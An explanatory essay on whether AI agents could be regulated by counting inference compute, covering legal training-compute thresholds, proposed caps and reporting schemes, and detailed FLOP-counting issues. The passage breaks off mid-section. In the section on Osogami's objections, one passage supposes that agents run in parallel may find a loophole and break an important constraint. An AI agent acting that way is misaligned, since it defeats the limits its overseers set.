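# Regulating AI Agents by Inference Compute: Why FLOPs Are a Poor Measure

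## Inference, FLOPs and the rules built on training compute

Inference compute is the arithmetic that computers do to run a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model, and training compute is the arithmetic they do to produce it. Engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Several governments have AI rules that impose extra legal duties on developers who use more than a set number of FLOPs, called a compute threshold, to train a model. Developers have since found that a finished model often does better when it computes for longer on each task. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, rely heavily on this extra computation, so some authors propose capping, licensing or reporting inference compute too.

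### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. It stores everything it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, the model works through trillions of tokens, predicting the next token at each position (the forward pass). The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, works back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. Post-training continues on more selective material, such as answers that people have rated or math problems whose solutions a program can check.

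Inference is the forward pass alone, with the parameters frozen. The model takes the user's text and computes which tokens are likely to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, so the same question takes many more passes. This is one form of inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on a task to get a better result.

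A chatbot answers and then waits for the user, while an agent runs the model in a loop. The software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on everything so far. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or hits a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the ability of such a system lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the example of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, where access to tools and databases improved the underlying model's work without additional training compute.

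### An amount, a rate and two formulas

FLOPs count the operations in a computation, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the rate at which hardware performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens FLOPs to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP/s would be its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used for training, at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a common number format. At that speed, one chip would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 FLOPs, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 28 hours. Real training runs typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to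 finish.

Both units have appeared in law. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs and computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s. The cluster rule applied to how much computing a facility could do per second, regardless of how much it had been used. The distinction also matters for caps on agents, because an agent under a FLOP/s limit can still use any number of FLOPs if it runs for long enough.

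A model's parameter count is enough to estimate the FLOPs it uses per token. In a forward pass, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 billion. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, or 4N, so training takes about 6N per token and 6ND for a run on D tokens. In a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

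These are approximations that leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap is small partly because most of the training texts were only about 8,000 tokens long. Erben and colleagues say the short formula would no longer be adequate if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

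Under the two formulas, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (2N × 3D = 6ND). For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A model with hundreds of millions of users can reach that total, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But an agent built on this model that processes half a million tokens during a task uses only about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly one part in 94 million of the training compute. An individual agent would therefore never reach a threshold written for training, even on a task that is long by today's standards, so a rule on inference would need separate thresholds.

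### The thresholds and the reasons for them

Three training-compute thresholds have shaped the debate. In September 2026, Ansari listed the European Union's threshold as in force and the US federal one as revoked. California's dates from 2025.

| Rule | Training-compute line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOPs | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force |
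| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOPs, alongside a revenue test | Transparency duties for developers | Enacted 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOPs (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |

The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it because of its capabilities or impact. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal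 requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

Regulators wanted to find the most capable models before those models reached the public. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reason for the 10^25 threshold, and adds that only a handful of companies were making such models. Capability is hard to measure, and it can't be tested until a model exists, but a developer can calculate training compute in advance as 6ND from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text. Erben and colleagues think that companies know they will cross the threshold by the time they commit chips to the final run, days or weeks before it starts.

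An outsider can also check the figure. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved gives a second estimate without requiring knowledge of the model's design. Erben and colleagues had both estimates for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size moves few models across a threshold.

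Cost was another attraction. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOPs of training costs around $7 million, so a threshold there spares most universities and small firms without an explicit exemption. Training compute also tracked ability. As it grows, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, and performance on practical tests tends to improve, though less evenly. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its law, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Even so, supporters made fairly modest claims for thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the threshold a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, and says it does not measure risk precisely.

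A filter of this kind becomes outdated because better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute, while growing budgets push ordinary models over a threshold meant for exceptional ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOPs and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical developments make that necessary. However, changing the threshold does not help when the same model can be weak or strong depending on how long its user lets it run.

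### What extra inference does to a training threshold

The best-known illustration comes from Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. A developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the European threshold. Someone then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and it performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOPs, which is a hundred times the threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on earlier research in which ten times more inference improved results about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The same paper offers a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude:

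effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

For the example, this gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOPs, close to Ord's round figure. The 0.7 is uncertain. Estimates in the research range from 0.5 to 1, so the model could perform like one trained with anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOPs. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 100, but both are above the European threshold of 10^25. If the rule of thumb holds, the model would need about 27 times its usual inference to reach that threshold.

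Increasing inference compute 10,000 times would be prohibitive for a company serving millions of people, but it may not be for a single question. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOPs. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10^14. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10^18, which is still only one part in 500,000 of the training compute. Ord therefore expects problems to come first from people who apply very large multipliers, perhaps 100,000 times, to a small number of important tasks. Getting the higher performance on every task would limit how many tasks can be run. With 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many.

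The illustration assumes that the model can use the extra computation. Ord cautions that many techniques for inference scaling hit a plateau, often after a few orders of magnitude, beyond which more compute does not help. Getting past a plateau takes research and engineering, so a person who gave an older model 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it. The gains also vary by task and are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. But Ord also notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, and he expects developers to keep pushing the plateaus back. The step from 10^24 to 10^27 is therefore best read as a possibility for a suitable model and task, not as a conversion rate that a regulator could apply to every system.

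Ord's conclusion became milder over 2025. In the first paper, he warned that inference scaling threatened to make governance by training thresholds unworkable. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version from October, Ord (2025) says that it complicates the thresholds. He argues that they may still be worth keeping, since heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still be among them. That seems right about the most capable systems, but it does less to support the assumption that regulators can safely ignore every model below the threshold.

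### Whether any law counts inference

None of the three rules imposes a duty once inference compute in deployment reaches a given amount. Ansari compares the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code, and finds that none addresses the subject. The comparison leaves out SB 53, but the California threshold that Ord describes is also based on training compute.

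The Code of Practice, which providers can sign as one way of meeting their duties under the EU AI Act, requires signatories to take inference compute into account, Ord notes. Testing a model only on quick answers would miss what it can do with more time to reason. But this requirement affects how providers assess models the law already covers, and no amount of inference compute brings a new model under the law.

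The Act also counts some inference as training. Its recitals list synthetic data generation, where one model writes text that another learns from, among the activities that add to cumulative training compute. Inference can account for most of the compute in a training process. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained on games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count all of that search as training compute. They would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it. They would also exclude all computation after release, reasoning that downstream users adopt the techniques involved, while the threshold is aimed at model developers.

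Ord sees a deeper problem with adding inference to the existing count, which is that the threshold would then regulate dangerous uses of a model rather than dangerous models. The same model would be covered when one customer left an agent running on a hard problem for a week, but not when another asked it for a recipe.

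## What a limit on inference compute would limit

A limit on inference compute could apply to the number of FLOPs used to produce one result, which differs between a single recipe and a week of work by an agent. It could also apply to how many operations a system performs each second, how many a model has performed since its release, or how many a data center is able to perform. Authors use "inference compute" for all of these, and a limit on one can leave the others almost unrestricted.

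### Four quantities

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that outperforms people across the board, asks governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOPs on the compute behind any single output. This total includes the training of the model that produced the output, so inference can use only what training leaves. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOPs would have 10^26 left. If it has 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for any given token), an agent that processes half a million tokens with it needs 10^17 FLOPs, or a billionth of the remainder. For ordinary work, the cap therefore limits only training. It could limit inference only where Aguirre's rules for tracing computation count a long history of earlier work toward the output.

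The same chapter limits an AI system's processing speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds compute thresholds in four. Two of the four cap processing speed, Aguirre's at 10^20 FLOP/s and *A Narrow Path* at 10^19 FLOP/s. All the limits on total FLOPs in the comparison apply to training or post-training, and none applies to a model's cumulative inference after release.

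*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses that cumulative total in a scheme where cloud companies would report unusually large spending on inference to a regulator. Aguirre also describes a version built into the chips. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would license a certain amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOPs or tokens. Once the user had used that amount, the chips would need new permission to continue.

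The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 applied to data centers with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, whose owners had to report them. Aguirre would use the same number to prohibit AI systems that run faster. Rates and amounts are easy to confuse here. Caputo, for example, prints the order's figure as 10^20 FLOPs, an amount that a single H100 at peak speed would get through in 28 hours.

One advantage of capacity as a measure is that outsiders can sometimes estimate it without seeing any software. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites can reliably detect facilities above that size by their cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 H100s uses chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Satellite detection is therefore reliable only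 above about 10^19 FLOP/s, the capacity of roughly 10,000 H100s. Aguirre wants closer verification of clusters from 10^18 FLOP/s, and another proposal in the comparison would monitor clusters from 16 H100s. Both would need other methods to find the smaller clusters, such as tracking chips from the factory.

Speed in FLOP/s also describes a cluster incompletely. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered adding the speed of memory and of the connections between chips, which help determine how much of the peak speed a system can use. They kept both for secondary checks because such complex and variable measures would make a poor trigger. Their plan was meant to stop large training runs, and a capacity limit suits agents even less well, because the same cluster can train a model, answer millions of simple questions or run one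 enormous search. Ord also points out that inference is much easier than training to spread over several locations, so one system could run in many data centers that are each below the limit.

Anthropic's proposal to let governments block dangerous deployments would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). These criteria include none of the four quantities.

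### What 10^20 FLOP/s amounts to

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so Aguirre's rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 100 megawatts. Those chips would be about half a percent of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million.

How many chips the cap would allow depends on how many bits they use for each number. A footnote in Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. On that basis the cap would allow only 10,000 B200s. But at 16 bits a B200 is little more than twice as fast as an H100, so the cap would allow more than 40,000. The footnote's figure makes sense only if the B200 uses much shorter numbers. A legal cap would therefore have to specify the number format.

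Tokens give a better idea of the scale. With 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs, so the cap allows

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second,

or 500 million. Caputo estimates that leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens, and a system at the cap would process that much text in a little over eight hours.

For comparison, Ansari lists the usage limits that AI companies published in May 2026. In the highest of Anthropic's numbered tiers, a customer could send up to 10 million input tokens per minute. The table below assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and an agent that processes 100 tokens per second.

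| Activity | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 1 in 5 million |
| A team of 1,000 agents | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One customer at the published limit | about 167,000 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A system at Aguirre's cap | 500 million | 10^20 | all of it |

These figures count operations that the chips actually perform. At 25 percent of peak speed, a company would need 400,000 H100s to perform 10^20 operations per second. If the regulator counted peak speed instead, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit while producing only 125 million tokens per second. Even without cheating, the choice of definition would change the number of chips allowed, and their output, by a factor of four.

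A larger uncertainty is whether the cap applies to one agent or a whole service. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time since the previous one. For a single model doing inference steadily, Aguirre approximates this rate by the speed of the whole cluster. That works if the cluster is producing one series of outputs. If it is answering a million unrelated people, each conversation is its own series with a tiny rate, though together they run at the cluster's speed.

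The chapter describes an AI system as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that Aguirre means everything that is working together. On that reading, about 5 million of the agents in the table could legally work on one project. If the cap covers a service, it would bind any company that needed more than 100,000 H100s to run a popular model, even if customers used the model only to get recipes. The company could perhaps comply by dividing its chips into separate clusters, which would leave each customer's agent as capable as before.

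Aguirre intends the caps mainly as a backstop against runaway improvement toward superintelligence, which explains why they are so high. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious harm. For less extreme systems, Aguirre relies more on legal liability. Developers could avoid the strictest form of liability by showing that their training compute and maximum inference rate were below a threshold set at a tenth of the caps or lower, which for inference means at most 10^19 FLOP/s. To show this, they would still need to know whose inference to add up.

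The two caps also interact. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds (about 116 days). If all its earlier work counted toward its latest output, it would reach the limit on total compute within four months, and sooner once its training was included.

Both caps would probably have to come down over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, a result that takes 10^27 FLOPs today would take 6 × 10^25 in three years. Aguirre accepts that if the most capable AI systems improved as fast, a computation limit would not stay useful for very long.

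### Reporting inference that exceeds training

Caputo's proposal sets no fixed threshold. Companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which host most closed models, would track inference compute and report it once it passed some level above the model's training compute. They would not report work that was authorized or came from a trusted party. The regulator could investigate what the reported compute was for.

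Inference has used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that point after 45 trillion, whether it has 10 billion active parameters or a trillion. A cloud company could therefore apply the rule by counting tokens, without learning the size of the model. Ansari examined four large providers and found that all of them already count tokens for each request.

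But 45 trillion tokens is a minimum, because Caputo would set the limit somewhere above training compute, and 6ND covers only pre-training. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, the model would have to process 90 trillion tokens just to match its training compute.

Caputo does not specify whether providers would add up the compute used by one customer or by everyone who uses the model, and the choice greatly affects how soon the total would reach 45 trillion tokens. A customer continuously sending 10 million tokens per minute would need about eight and a half years, by which time the model would be long obsolete. A service with 100 million daily users, each accounting for 10,000 tokens a day, would get there in 45 days. A service that ran the 100-billion-parameter model at Aguirre's cap would take 25 hours.

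The rule would therefore hardly ever produce a report if compute were counted per customer, and would produce one for every popular chatbot if it were counted per model. Neither version would detect the case Ord expects first, in which someone uses perhaps 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important questions. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained with 10^24 FLOPs, each question would take only about 1/50,000 of the training compute.

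Tying the level to training compute also gives the most heavily trained models the largest allowance. The reporting level for a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs would be a hundred times as high as for one trained with 10^24, although the first model would probably be more capable from the start. That is strange for a rule about dangerous capabilities, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to detect when deployment has used more compute than development.

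Caputo also discusses a broader rule, under which all the compute used in a model's development and deployment would count toward its status as a frontier model. Applied to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, this rule would cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs once it had used another 9 × 10^24 on inference. A model with 100 billion active parameters would again need to process 45 trillion tokens to use that much. Its legal status would then change because of how much people had used it, even though the model itself had not changed since its release.

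Caputo is fairly cautious about these ideas. Monitoring inference is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to learn what customers are doing with the compute. It might also fail if dangerous uses don't need extraordinary amounts of compute, since they would then look like ordinary use in the provider's records. The proposal also depends on inference happening in the cloud, so it would miss an openly available model that someone runs on their own hardware.

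### A lower threshold for models that can use more inference

Ord objected to adding inference to a training threshold because the law would then depend on how people use a model. Ord sketches a two-tier threshold that avoids this problem. One tier would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOPs of pre-training. The other would start much lower, perhaps at 10^24, and cover only models whose developers had post-trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. A model's status would be settled before its release, so nobody would have to monitor how people use it.

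The distance between the tiers seems reasonable if Ord's rule of thumb is about right. A model trained with 10^24 FLOPs would need about 720 times as much inference (2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude) to perform like one trained with 10^26. That is well within the factor of 10,000 that separated OpenAI's o3 from its smallest reasoning model. A model trained with 10^23 FLOPs would need about 19,000 times its usual inference, which is outside that factor but not by much, so leaving it out is defensible for now.

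Ord acknowledges that the repair makes the law more complicated and leaves it with fewer bright lines. The difficulty is deciding which post-training counts. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two approaches to a similar problem. One proposal would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOPs, which is easy to state but would miss an effective method that used less compute. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, so somebody would have to judge whether a modification had increased them.

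Some inference scaling also needs no special post-training. An outside program can sample a hundred answers from an ordinary model and keep the best one, or use the model to search through possible plans. A developer could leave out the post-training that triggers the lower tier and let customers add such a program themselves. If nearly all developers train their models to reason, the lower tier becomes the effective threshold. At Erben and colleagues' estimated price for training, 10^24 FLOPs would cost around $700,000, which some universities and small firms can afford. The fix would then lose much of the selectivity that made training thresholds attractive.

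### Osogami's pitfalls

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers inference compute as a basis for regulating agents and rejects it in favor of limits on how long they act without human intervention. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, allows that counting inference may work for some agents, but sees several problems with it for advanced ones:

- The cost of inference varies drastically between models, and developers design some of them, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, to need less.
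- FLOPs do not easily capture the effective amount of computation.
- Researchers know far less about how ability grows with inference than about how it grows with training. They have studied only a few methods, and the results depend heavily on the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, together or without knowing about each other, and separate agents can influence each other's decisions by chance.
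- It is often unclear what counts as a single run, because an agent can store its results and another agent can use them later.
- An agent that keeps learning can turn expensive reasoning into a habit. Once it has found a good sequence of steps, it can fine-tune its model to produce the whole sequence at once, and afterwards it needs little inference for the same task.

Parallel runs affect risk as well as measurement. Agents often search for solutions partly at random, so running more copies makes it more likely that one solves the task, and also that one finds a loophole and breaks an important constraint. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a constraint this way, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs does so is about 63 percent, even though no single run uses more FLOPs than before.

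Osogami gives no measurements for any of these problems, and they don't affect every kind of limit equally. Unclear boundaries between runs would undermine a cap on the compute behind one output, but not a limit on a data center's capacity, which is the same however customers divide their work. Parallel copies of a model can each stay under a speed limit for one system, but a cumulative limit for the model would count them all. Differences in efficiency between models affect all four kinds of limit, because they change how much work an agent can do per FLOP.

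## Counting the operations behind an agent's output

Osogami's complaint that FLOPs do not easily capture the effective amount of computation applies even to one agent doing one job. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate of 2N FLOPs per token for models that mostly processed 1,024 tokens at a time and used all their parameters on each one. Agents now often run on models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token and can process a million tokens at a time, so the estimate needs several corrections.

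### Active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 384 experts in each layer and uses six per token, plus one that every token passes through. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token, so N is 49 billion and 2N is about 10^11 FLOPs per token. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an estimate 33 times too high.

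An outsider can make this correction only if the developer publishes the number of active parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, uses the active count in its formula, or the total if the active count is unavailable. A regulator who did the same would overstate the compute of developers who did not publish the active count. This might give them a useful incentive to disclose it, but the measurements would be inaccurate until they did.

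### The cost of a long text

Attention, which the 2N estimate leaves out, costs more as the text gets longer. In a standard model, a token that follows n others needs about

2N + 4 × layers × width × n FLOPs,

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token internally. The 4 comes from two steps, comparing the new token with each earlier one and combining information from them, which each take one multiplication and one addition per number. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) has 12 in the same place because training also includes the backward pass.

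Kaplan and colleagues used a factor of 2 instead of 4, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that two other papers count twice as many operations for attention as they did. Kaplan's figure is about right as an average over a whole text, because the average token comes after only half of the others. For the last token of a long text, it is half the correct number.

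For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the 2N term is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs. Attention adds the following:

| Earlier tokens | FLOPs for attention, per token | Compared with 2N |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.4 × 10^9 | 4% |
| 53,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | equal |
| 200,000 | 5.2 × 10^11 | 3.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 19 times |

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) says that one can often leave attention out of the operation count, but it treats 2,048 tokens as a long text. An agent that has been reading files and tool results for an hour may be far past the point where attention accounts for most of the operations.

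The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act contain an error in the test for when attention can be ignored. Kaplan and colleagues ignored attention because the width of their models was much larger than a twelfth of the text length. The Commission instead compares a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters. For a text of 200,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 17,000. A model with 70 billion parameters far exceeds that, so the test would treat attention as negligible even though it makes up almost four fifths of the FLOPs at that length. This error does little harm for models trained mostly on short texts, but it would matter a lot if someone copied the test into a rule for agents.

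Developers have also been redesigning attention to use less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternates between two methods. In about half its layers, it merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores all the entries for relevance and attends only to the top 1,024. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, each new token attends to about 1,000 or 8,000 entries, depending on the layer, plus the latest 128 tokens unmerged. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this takes 27 percent of the compute per token that the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, would need, even though the new model has more active parameters.

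These savings mean that a general formula can give an estimate that is much too low or much too high. At a million tokens, the 2N estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 10^11 FLOPs per token, and the standard formula with attention gives about 1.8 × 10^12. The model's published dimensions imply about 3 × 10^11 (about 1.2 × 10^11 of it for relevance scoring), which is three times the first estimate and a sixth of the second. Even a correct formula for this model would soon be out of date, because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published a few months later, describes a different arrangement of layers with a revised version of the compression.

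### Reading, writing and the cache

A model can process a whole prompt in one pass because all the tokens are already available, while it generates its answer one token at a time. Pope and colleagues analyze these two phases separately because the phases use the hardware very differently, but the formula for FLOPs per token is the same in both.

Attention needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token, its keys and values. A key–value cache stores them, so the model can continue a text without processing the earlier part again. If the software deletes the cache, the model has to process the whole text again to recompute them.

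How much this matters for an agent is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an agent works for 40 rounds, and each round adds 5,000 tokens to its text, of which it reads 4,500 as tool results and writes 500. This general shape is realistic: *AgentServe* (2026) finds that agent workloads consistently start with a long read from scratch and continue with resumed reads and short stretches of writing. The final text has 200,000 tokens. With a cache that lasts throughout, the model processes each of them once. If the service deletes the cache after every round, the model processes

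5,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 5,000 × 820 = 4.1 million tokens.

The agent reads and writes the same text and takes the same actions in both cases, but the second count is about 20 times as high.

The gap is slightly smaller in FLOPs. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the session with a cache takes 2.8 × 10^16 FLOPs for the parameters and 5.2 × 10^16 for attention, or 8.0 × 10^16 in total. Without a cache between rounds, it takes 1.3 × 10^18, which is 16 times as much. The ratio falls because the model reprocesses the beginning of the text most often, and attention takes fewer FLOPs per token there.

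Services have good reasons to delete caches. In *AgentPerfBench* (2026), coding agents needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 by the time 40 sessions ran at once. DeepSeek moves caches to disk, and it has three strategies for the part that covers the most recent tokens in each layer. It can save all of this part, save it at intervals, or save none of it and recompute what it needs when a session resumes. With the last strategy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reprocess up to 128 × 61, or about 7,800, tokens at the start of a round, which is more than the 5,000 new tokens in the example. The company weighs storage against computation when choosing a strategy, and the user sees the same answer with all three.

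### Drafts that the model throws away

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one that differs from its own choice, discards the rest and adds one token of its own. *TALON* (2026) calls it wasted computation when tokens after the mismatch are discarded even though they were right.

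*Exstill* (2026) gives the example of a draft that yields 4.4 tokens per pass. If the draft model had proposed a single sequence of five tokens, the large model would process six tokens per pass, or 1.4 for each one it kept. But some systems propose a branching tree, and *ChainFlow* (2026) uses one with 32 candidates. If that tree also yielded 4.4 tokens per pass, the large model would process 7.5 tokens for each one it kept. The agent in the example writes 20,000 of its 200,000 tokens, so the total the large model processes would rise by 65 percent to 330,000, before counting the draft model's own work.

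Speculative decoding can use more FLOPs to produce the same text sooner. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) explains that processing the rejected tokens adds little time when a chip serves a single user, because fetching the model's parameters from memory takes most of the time anyway. A cap on FLOPs would discourage the technique without making the agent any less capable.

### Short numbers and outside programs

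The number format affects the count for a single session, as well as how many chips a speed cap would allow. Chips can work with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it is unclear whether a 4-bit multiplication should count as a whole FLOP. If every operation counts equally, the session with a cache takes 8.0 × 10^16 FLOPs in any format. If operations count in proportion to their bits, with a 16-bit operation counting as one FLOP, running the whole session in 4-bit arithmetic would reduce the count to 2.0 × 10^16.

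DeepSeek's figure of 27 percent is a weighted count of this kind, in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs" (FP8 is an 8-bit format). Weighting by speed instead of bits would tie the count to the hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers, but that future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. The same calculation would then count as fewer speed-weighted FLOPs on a newer chip. Some systems also use integer arithmetic, which a law that counts "floating-point operations" would leave out if read literally.

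Agents also cause computation outside the model, and where it runs can determine whether it is counted. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) moves the splitting of text into tokens from the server's ordinary processor to the AI chip, where it needs about half a percent of the chip's instruction slots. A rule that counted only operations on AI chips would include this work only after the move.

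Tokenization adds too few operations to matter much, but an agent's tools may add many. A program that runs for an hour on an ordinary processor at 10^11 FLOP/s adds 3.6 × 10^14 FLOPs, less than half a percent of the session. If the agent instead spends the hour running a simulation or training a small model on an H100, the program could use up to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, 45 times as many as the agent's own model. Leaving tools out would miss most of the computation in that case, but including them would require measuring every program, search engine and database the agent used.

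### Theoretical, executed and available operations

"The compute an agent used" can mean the number of operations that a formula gives for its text, the number the chips executed, or the number the chips could have performed in the time they were reserved. These counts are fairly similar for a well-run training job, but they can differ greatly for an agent.

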